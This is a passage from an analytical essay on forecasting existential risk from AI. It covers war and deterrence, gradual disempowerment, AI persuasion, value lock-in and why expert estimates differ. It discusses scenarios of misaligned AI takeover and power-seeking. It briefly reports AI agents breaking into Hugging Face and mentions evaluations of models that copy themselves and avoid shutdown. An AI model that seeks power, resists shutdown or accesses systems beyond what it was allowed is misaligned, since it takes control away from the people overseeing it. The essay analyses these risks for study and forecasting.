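AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers critics by arguing that states have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage anyway. If so, much of the instability would exist even if no government adopted the doctrine, and agreed limits might reduce it. This is a reasonable argument for discussing limits in advance, but it leaves open how governments would recognise a violation. RAND researchers propose a different approach, AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.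 In the inequality above, this would lower p for a would-be attacker and lower r for the United States, because falling behind would be less disastrous.

Deterrence by sabotage could slow AI development, which would probably reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, but an attack on a data centre could also start an unintended war between the coalitions.

### Weapons worse than nuclear ones

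AI could also make a war deadlier once it starts. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers war the biggest threat among the catastrophes people might cause with AI, and rates it highly severe and moderately plausible. It expects pathogens and cyberattacks to become dangerous first, then autonomous drones and faster weapons research, and much later advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons.

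Its illustrative scenario, the "60-Second War", begins with tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and AGI. An arms race produces lethal bioweapons, drone swarms and new kinds of nuclear weapon. China then invades Taiwan, and the resulting war is more destructive than a nuclear war would have been.

New weapons mainly raise U and X. They may not raise the chance of war, since governments that fear each other's arsenals may be more careful. But that caution depends on knowing roughly what the other side has, which would be hard if AI produced new weapons every few months.

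### Automation and escalation

Nuclear deterrence works only if each side can still retaliate after an attack. AI that helped a state locate its enemy's mobile launchers would make retaliation less certain. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports a study's warning that such a system would be destabilising even if people only believed it worked. A system that almost worked might be more dangerous than a perfect one, perhaps because the attacker would miss some missiles and the other side would fire them.

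Automation can also leave people too little time to catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Some forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated nuclear risk by listing such near misses and giving each a chance of ending in war. With five near misses at 2% each, the total chance of war is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If faster systems raised the chance per incident to 6%, the total would be about 27%.

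Armed forces already use AI in planning attacks. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help prioritize targets and put together strikes. This is still a long way from letting AI launch nuclear weapons, a decision that the United States and China have both said humans must control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war anytime soon. But human control offers less protection if a president has five minutes to decide and gets all her information from an AI system.

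### AI systems with their own aims

In a later war, AI systems might fight for their own aims, with humans on both sides or caught between them. If a misaligned system starts the war to take power, the forecaster counts it as a takeover. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities or treat prisoners decently, partly because each side had its own cities and soldiers to protect. An AI system may have no civilians or territory, which would make such limits harder to agree on.

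People could then die without being targeted, for instance if two AI systems destroyed the power and food supplies of each other's allies. Survival might depend, as it might after a takeover, on whether the AI systems still needed human workers or cared about people at all.

### How likely a great-power war is

In October 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Their combined figure for war was 25%, from five answers between 20% and 40%. For a third world war it was 15%, from four answers between 10% and 40%. Their summary table gives 23% and 12%, with ranges that start at 18% and 5%. Adding one more forecaster who answered 18% and 5% reproduces both table figures, so the table probably includes someone missing from the detailed lists.

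The forecaster who gave war 40% explained how superintelligence affected the answer. This forecaster saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 60% chance of such a war if it arrived, and a 25% chance if it didn't:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%

This forecaster therefore estimates that war is 2.4 times as likely if superintelligence arrives, and about 1.6 times as likely on average. Some of that increase may belong to the takeover pathway, because the forecaster found it hard to decide whether to count misaligned takeovers as wars. Another member calculated 21.5% purely from death rates between 1400 and 2000, so that estimate doesn't account for any effect of AI.

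The group also gave AI a 10% chance of causing a million deaths in a year, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 40%. This can't be added to the figure for war, since a war fought with AI could count toward both. The forecaster who answered 40% gave a 70% chance of such a disaster if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it didn't, and included AI-powered wars in both estimates.

The participant in an online discussion who gave a 15% chance of an engineered pandemic also gave a 15% chance of nuclear war in the next ten years, mostly because of extreme tensions during a period of very rapid AI progress. That is about three times the estimate of the tournament's superforecasters, who in 2022 gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, or about 5% per decade. The participant thinks civilisation would probably rebuild after a nuclear war.

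Since then, RAND researchers have argued for a lower m in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Besides preventive attacks and accidents, they considered whether AI might make aggression easier, give leaders hawkish advice, or cause unrest at home that leaders try to redirect against foreign enemies. They judged all six routes unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear weapons still discourage aggression. They give no multiplier, but someone who agrees with them should keep m close to 1.

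### Why most forecasters expect survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the tournament's median probabilities for nuclear disasters by 2100. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe.

| Group | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Implied chance that catastrophe ends in extinction |
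|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| General existential risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 1 in 10 |
| College graduates | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |

Every group surveyed thought a nuclear catastrophe would probably leave survivors, though only 13 nuclear experts answered. Forecasters expected most of the explosions to be in the Northern Hemisphere and saw little reason for anyone to bomb the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. RAND's researchers also expect survivors. They write in Scientific American that nuclear fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

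Nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, was the main source of disagreement. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. No one has been able to test models of nuclear winter against a real nuclear war.

The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe ending in extinction is 1 in 500 for the 2030 deadline, 1 in 183 for 2050 and 1 in 54 for 2100. These ratios of medians are rough, but they suggest that the superforecasters expect later catastrophes to be deadlier. The tournament's written arguments listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk as an open question.

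To cause extinction, a war would have to kill the people who survived the first exchange. A pathogen might reach isolated communities that the bombs missed, or climate damage might end food production everywhere. AI could also remove the usual limits on how long a war lasts. Human armies run out of soldiers and supplies, but automated factories could keep making weapons. Those weapons could continue searching for targets after the governments that ordered the war were gone.

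### Multiplying the factors

The table shows how a forecaster might estimate the risk over ten years, with and without superintelligence.

| Factor | Without superintelligence | With superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| W: great-power war if AI had no influence | 10% | 10% |
| m: AI's effect on that chance | 1 | 2.4 |
| U: unlimited escalation | 5% | 30% |
| X: extinction given that | 0.5% | 10% |
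| Product | 0.0025% | 0.72% |

The 10% matches the lowest answers on Samotsvety's detailed list for a third world war. For U, the superforecasters' 1.83% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2050 is about 0.65% per decade, or roughly 5% of Samotsvety's figures for a world war. The first X comes from the superforecasters' ratio for 2050, and the 2.4 comes from the Samotsvety forecaster. The 30% and the 10% in the right-hand column are invented values for a war with new weapons that could keep killing after the first exchange.

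With a 40% chance of superintelligence, the total is 0.4 × 0.72% + 0.6 × 0.0025%, or about 0.29%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying would understate the total at 0.10%, because superintelligence raises m, U and X in the same futures. The two columns differ by a factor of 288, the product of a 2.4-fold difference in m, a 6-fold difference in U and a 20-fold difference in X. Better evidence about new weapons and survivors would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better predictions of whether war will start.

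If the risk stayed at 0.29% per decade, it would add up to about 2% by 2100, but it may change over time. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten this period. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors who hurry neglect safety. If Kreps is right, much of the century's war risk could fall within a few years, and extending the 0.29% rate to 2100 would overstate the total.

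## Loss of wisdom and gradual loss of control

People could give up control a little at a time, or lose the judgement they need to use that control well, until they can no longer recover either. Unlike a war or a sudden AI takeover, this pathway may have no single moment at which things go wrong.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the familiar view, which it calls the decisive hypothesis, with an alternative it calls the accumulative hypothesis. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include manipulation, security failures, mass surveillance and economic disruption, none of which would end humanity on its own.

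This pathway covers cases where people hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back, where AI persuasion and dependence on AI ruin their collective judgement, or where they fix bad values permanently. If the final shock is a war or an engineered plague, a forecaster using the four pathways counts the catastrophe under the pathway for that shock.

### Handing over decisions

The best-known version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever plots to take it. Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, the need disappears. The process could go like this:

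1. Companies replace their workers and then their managers with AI, because companies that don't do so fall behind.
2. Governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes, so they have less reason to listen to them. Officials let AI systems draft laws and run the administration.
3. AI systems produce most of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that stopped people from working or raising children tended to die out, but now it could spread anyway.
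4. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. People without an income have less political influence, for example, and so less chance of changing how companies use AI.
5. Humans may still hold the highest offices, but nobody can supply food and power without the AI systems, so nobody can take back control.

Chin describes how this could kill people without anyone intending it, if workers lose their jobs to AI and can then no longer afford what they need to survive.

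*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people who lose their wages don't necessarily lose their power, because humans would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. People with money can also choose which culture to pay for. Most people might still lose their influence, but it is hard to see why the few who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs. They are few enough to make a deal with each other, and if alignment is solved, each can ask a truthful AI whether the current course leads to disaster.

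The author guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is one-tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A forecaster who agrees should put most of the risk outside this pathway. Forecasters should count rule by a small human elite in the remainder and a takeover by misaligned AI in the first pathway.

Supporters of the original argument answer that competition puts cautious teams at a disadvantage. They imagine two rival teams of humans and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The supporters expect the first team to win and its humans to lose control in the process. Critics respond that an aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let its owners decide how to use what it gains.

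The two sides therefore disagree about how much growth owners give up by staying in charge. Suppose careful owners start with 90% of all wealth, and careless owners, who hand everything over to AI, see their wealth grow by 8% a year. If staying in charge lowers the careful owners' growth rate by three percentage points, their share falls to 35% after a century. If it lowers the rate by a tenth of a point, they still have 89%.

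The author still thinks it much more plausible that some humans keep power, but makes the strongest case that everyone loses it. In this scenario, about twenty companies sell AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People come to accept these systems spending resources on the systems' own aims, and they prefer assistants that play down the danger. Those who object use AI less, so they become poorer and less influential. The slight misalignment would have to last for years, which the author doubts because people would have millions of very capable AI systems working on the problem.

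Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both describe a society that slides towards disaster without fighting back. Their models include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People also react to what they expect, just as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. This is a good reason to lower the probability of a quiet slide, but some of the probability removed should move to the war pathway, since resistance can turn into violent conflict.

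### Persuasion and dependence

People will resist only if they notice something is wrong. At first, they might ask AI for advice because it is usually better than their own judgement. They then stop checking the answers and eventually lose the skills to do so. If the advice becomes biased, most people follow it, and anyone suspicious asks another AI system with the same bias. The loss becomes permanent when nobody has both the ability to see the mistake and the influence to correct it.

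Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, described two versions of this problem in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). In one, nobody intends any harm. Human values developed in familiar conditions and may lead people to judge badly in very different ones, much as an AI system can fail on cases unlike its training data. An AI trying to find out what people like best could put them in such unfamiliar conditions.

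In the other version, people use AI to change each other's values for their own benefit. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage. It is easy to measure whether someone has changed her mind, so an AI can learn to change people's minds. Training an AI to protect her is harder, because the AI has to tell manipulation from a good argument.

There is now strong evidence that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

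The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching the debaters did not significantly improve their results. The AI systems lost their advantage only when the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that they were more persuasive because they supplied more information. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

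The total number of factual claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims, which is a more worrying finding for collective judgement. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the claims were false.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

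Shifting one opinion by two points is very far from destroying a society's judgement. The participants were paid volunteers who had short text conversations with strangers, so the experiments don't show what years of daily conversation with a trusted assistant would do. They also don't show what happens when opposing sides both use AI, or whether people become worse at reasoning. An AI that argues accurately might leave people better informed. A forecaster can use the study to raise her probability that AI can mislead many people, but she needs other evidence to conclude that the damage would be lasting and widespread.

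### Fixing values too early

People could also make a permanent mistake, known as value lock-in, while their judgement is still as good as it is today. Suppose a society sincerely agrees on a set of values and builds them into the AI systems that run its courts, schools and police. Those systems teach the values to children, reject proposals to change them, and train their own successors to do the same. After a few generations, hardly anyone wants a change, and the few who do cannot make one.

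No past society could reliably lock in its values, because rulers die and their successors often disagree with them. AI systems don't age, and they can make exact copies of themselves. If a European government of 1700 had been able to fix its moral views forever, slavery might still be legal. Dai's first problem makes lock-in more dangerous, because values that work well enough today may turn out badly in a world transformed by AI.

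Avoiding all long-term commitments is also risky, because people's values might then drift towards whatever the most persuasive AI recommends. Some commitments, such as a lasting ban on designing pathogens, are probably worth making early. The probability of a bad lock-in therefore depends more on whether people keep a workable way to revise their long-term commitments than on whether they make them.

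### A risk and a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. An existential risk is a way the catastrophe could happen, such as an engineered pandemic, while a risk factor makes catastrophe more likely but need not be one itself. Ord's main example of a risk factor is great-power war, which could push countries into building more dangerous weapons even if the war left most people alive.

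Ord also describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes as typical of the conventional view. Her position is closer to Ord's than this contrast suggests, because many of the harms she describes leave society less able to survive the next shock, which makes them risk factors in Ord's sense.

Loss of judgement can be both a risk and a risk factor, which makes it easy to count twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that collective judgement gets much worse. She thinks takeover, war and pathogens together carry a 5% risk if it doesn't and a 15% risk if it does. Their combined probability is

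0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%

If judgement were certain to hold up, the figure would be 5%, so bad judgement adds four percentage points. She also thinks that in 5% of the futures with bad judgement, the bad judgement ruins everything without any of the other catastrophes. That adds another two percentage points (0.4 × 5%), for a total of 11%.

She can leave the four points with the other pathways, which treats bad judgement as a multiplier, or she can move them to the line for loss of wisdom:

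| Where she puts the four points | Takeover, war and pathogens | Loss of wisdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other pathways | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| With loss of wisdom | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| In both places, by mistake | 9% | 6% | 15% |

Under the four questions that define the pathways, a war that foolish leaders start counts as a war, so the first method applies. The 2% for loss of wisdom therefore understates how much good judgement matters. Ord measures a risk factor by how far the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as possible. Here the total would fall from 11% to 5%, and that drop of six percentage points is three times the figure for loss of wisdom.

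This also affects which remedies look worthwhile. A comment on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* suggests using AI to improve people's reasoning, because most people with economic and political power would strongly oppose human extinction if they saw it coming. In the example, such a tool would reduce the risk from every pathway.

### The figures and what they refer to

Few people have given a number for this pathway, and those who have were estimating different events:

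| Source | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch | Humanity gradually cedes control to AGI, and this leads to extinction | "additional 50%" |
| Christiano, 2023 | The future becomes irreversibly worse within ten years of powerful AI, without takeover or mass death | 15% |
| Survey of AI safety and governance researchers, 2020 | AI gradually moves the future away from what people want, given that AI has caused an existential catastrophe | median of 10–12.5% |

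For someone who puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, the survey's figure is only about one percentage point. Christiano's 15% also covers part of the remainder.

Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, gives by far the highest estimate. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he puts the chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AGI systems at about 35%, then adds the 50% for a gradual loss of control afterwards. If both are shares of all futures, the total is 85%. If the 50% applies only to futures that survive the first danger, the total is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 67.5%. A commenter on the post questioned whether the two dangers are separate, since AI capable of causing extinction quickly would make the slow route redundant.

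A gradual loss of control has no clear date, so any estimate of its probability is hard to check. People might still vote and hold office in 2100 but be unable to change course if they tried. Observers who agreed on every fact about that world could still disagree about whether the catastrophe had already happened.

A slow process gives people more chances to correct it, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counts as a reason for optimism. Suppose people have three decades to reverse course, with a 30% chance of doing so in each. The chance that they never do is 0.7³, or 34%. But if their judgement is getting worse, the chance of a reversal might fall to 20% in the second decade and 10% in the third. The chance that they never reverse course is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50%.

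Forecasters also disagree about whether people would survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about humans losing influence, but *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says they would be unlikely to live long afterwards. If a forecaster gives permanent disempowerment by this route a 4% chance, applying Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would imply a 1% risk of extinction. With a 90% chance instead, the risk would be 3.6%. Even then, most of that risk could fall outside the period that the usual surveys and tournaments cover, because the last people might die long after 2100.

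## Why experts' estimates differ

Two well-informed people can work through the same pathways and reach totals that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). Each estimate depends on its author's views about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to align and how well governments will respond. People may also be estimating different events or using different deadlines, treat claims about unprecedented events differently, or have entered the field for different reasons.

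### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on which causes matter most. For the paper, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

The institute picked eleven sceptics from its earlier tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the other group, it wanted eleven people who would probably put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

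For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and met their opponents on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

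The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political response to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of this gap.

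The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics is much larger than usual. The concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics', whereas in the tournament the AI experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'.

### Different events and deadlines

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about milder outcomes and a much later deadline. These are the medians:

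| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes at least one of several bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| The same bad outcomes, by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The bad outcomes in the last two rows are extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

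The fairest way to divide up the gap is on a logarithmic scale, which counts every tenfold difference equally, because ratios multiply. On that scale, asking about the list of bad outcomes instead of existential catastrophe removes about 70% of the gap. Moving the deadline to 3023 removes most of the rest, because the two groups see similar overall chances of a bad outcome but expect it at different times. The sceptics see a 12% chance of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and a 20% chance after 2200, compared with 3% and 1% for the concerned group.

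This doesn't mean that the two groups agree. The ratio can't be large when the lower estimate is already 30%, and the sceptics may mostly be thinking of bad outcomes that people survive. Everyone answered the same questions, so the disagreement about extinction by 2100 is real. The groups' estimates of the probability that AI will kill most people still differ by a factor of 32 (second row), so the disagreement isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

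Public estimates often differ because people are estimating the probability of different events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano's estimate as about 50%, which is close to his 46% for any irreversible harm but more than twice his 22% for takeover. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* broadly shared the concerned group's views, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

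The difference can be much bigger when "catastrophe" has a low threshold. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

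A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Someone could therefore accept the 21.5% and still put extinction far below 1%, so these numbers are less alarming than they look next to the tournament's.

The experts also spread their probabilities widely, giving substantial weight to both catastrophic outcomes and the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues infer that the experts were more uncertain about how large the harm would be than about whether it would occur. Extinction lies far beyond the top of their scale, so people who agree about everything on the scale could still disagree completely about extinction.

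### Expectations of AI progress

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned group both thought very capable AI would probably exist this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group's median was 88%.

They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they thought robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful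 AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision.

World output growing by more than 15% in a single year would be a sign that AI was transforming the economy. The concerned group gave such growth a 43% chance of happening by 2070, and the sceptics gave it 2%. If it happened, the groups' median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe would be 26% and 0.5%. The concerned group's median would still be 52 times the sceptics', so only about a quarter of the gap between them would close.

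It would remove so little partly because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. Some took the growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was doing so much useful work.

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament also suggest that differences in expected AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar compares these forecasts with the assumptions of Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch assumed 34–91%. Over ten years, spending would grow about threefold at the superforecasters' highest rate,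 sixfold at the experts' highest and nineteenfold at Epoch's lowest. The experts' spending forecasts were much closer to the superforecasters' than to Epoch's assumptions, yet their median probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'.

### Different views of alignment

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed most about what powerful AI would want. They gave separate estimates for three ways AI could lead to extinction by 2100:

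| Cause of extinction | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| Humans use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

Sceptics think misuse is slightly more likely to cause extinction than an AI acting on its own, while the concerned group thinks misuse is far less likely to. A ratio of 17 is still large, but it is far smaller than 600.

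The sceptics argue that an AI could have an enormous range of aims, and only a few would be better served by killing everyone. They expect AI to absorb human values from the data it learns from. They also think deception and violence have drawbacks for the AI, and that developers would notice them early. Like Carlsmith, the concerned participants reply that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to seek power, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. They doubt that developers can reliably specify limits that prevent power-seeking. They add that even if most developers managed it, somebody would eventually build a system with an open-ended aim, and the limited systems might not be able to stop it.

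One forecast gives a rough measure of how much this matters by asking participants to imagine that, by 2030, researchers had a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe would then be 2%. The sceptics' would stay at 0.1%, because they never thought alignment was the main thing keeping people safe. That would cut the ratio between the two medians to 20 and remove a little under half of the gap. No other single disagreement about AI itself seems to explain as much of it.

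### What to assume before there is proof

The rest of the gap comes more from how people treat a claim that history cannot confirm. The sceptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they want strong evidence before they accept that humanity could disappear within decades. The concerned group starts from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, so they find it natural that a more capable newcomer would be dangerous and want strong evidence that AI will be different.

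Each side thinks the other's outcome needs many separate things to happen. "Non-extinction looks conjunctive," one concerned participant wrote, meaning that survival depends on several things all going right. Sceptics said that extinction also depends on several things all happening. Carlsmith's six premises and the survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors differ in the same way. This difference in framing can change an estimate a great deal even if nobody disputes the facts.

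The groups also trust different kinds of reasoning. Concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that we can learn much about the future from such arguments. This explains why eight weeks of discussion changed estimates so little. A sceptic can follow an argument about instrumental convergence, find no mistake in it and still barely change her estimate, because she has seen many plausible arguments of that kind turn out wrong.

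I don't think anyone can say precisely how much these defaults contribute to the differences, but they could easily matter. Freitas-Groff's two ways of averaging the same base rates give results that differ more than a hundredfold.

### One pair's gap in odds

A large gap between estimates can come from several smaller gaps, as it did among Carlsmith's reviewers. Two participants, to whom Rosenberg and colleagues give the aliases Blake and Yael, are another example. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%.

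The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

Blake: 0.002 / 0.998 = 0.0020, or about 1 to 500

Yael: 0.229 / 0.771 = 0.297, or about 1 to 3.4

Yael's odds are therefore about 150 times Blake's. Suppose, for simplicity, that both are thinking only of misaligned AI. The estimates for the first step below are their groups' medians, and the rest are invented to show one way they could have reached their totals. Each estimate is conditional on the steps before it.

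| Step | Blake | Yael | Yael ÷ Blake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.98 |
| It becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity by 2100 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Its aims would lead it to destroy humanity | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| It succeeds | 22% | 65% | 2.95 |
| Product | 0.20% | 22.9% | 116 |

The four ratios multiply to 116. Converting to odds multiplies this by 0.998 / 0.771, or about 1.3, because Yael also gives survival a lower probability, so their odds differ by a factor of 150. Their estimates differ by no more than a factor of ten on any single step, and they practically agree on the first. On the logarithmic scale, the AI's aims account for nearly half of the difference in their probabilities, and the other two disputed steps account for the rest.

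If Yael persuades Blake to accept her 50% for the AI's aims, his total rises from 0.2% to 2%, and they are still almost 21 percentage points apart. If Blake persuades Yael to accept his 5%, her total falls to 2.3% and the gap nearly closes. Agreeing about the AI's aims therefore removes 8% of the gap in percentage points if Blake changes his mind and 91% if Yael does, so a sceptic can change his mind about something important and still have a low total.

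*The Economics of p(doom)* does something similar for well-known experts by choosing four component probabilities that roughly reproduce each person's published total. Many other combinations would give the same totals, so this kind of exercise can suggest where forecasters might disagree, but only the forecasters can confirm it.

### The search for cruxes

The participants in the adversarial collaboration tried to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think existential catastrophe was if it happened.

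The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. For Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
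| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
| Catastrophe by 2100, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

A yes would push the median pair further apart, and a no would bring them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two results by a compromise between the pair's forecasts, and expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 to 21.5 points, or by about 5%. This was the best question the project found for narrowing the gap.

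The question's main expected effect is to lower worried people's estimates if the answer is no. A yes would raise the sceptics' median tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes was unlikely.

Questions that people often argue about had very little effect on the estimates. Neither group's median participant would change their estimate if US economic growth reached 4% a year, if the US government required companies to test AI before release, or if AI became a partisan issue. The incidents of 2026 may not have changed the estimates much either. One question was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into Hugging Face arguably come close to this. But the sceptics' median estimate would be 0.20% if a developer did try to disable such a system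 and 0.12% if none did.

The 5% applies to one question at a time, and nobody asked the participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Even a very good question about 2030 also can't settle much of what happens between then and 2100. For both reasons, the 5% doesn't prove that evidence is useless.

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would move to 1% if the median superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5%. The concerned group would fall to 6% if three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't move at all. Learning from people whose judgement you trust is reasonable, but if everyone in a group does it, their estimates are far from independent, and the group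 could stay wrong for a long time while its members reassure each other.

### Who studies the subject

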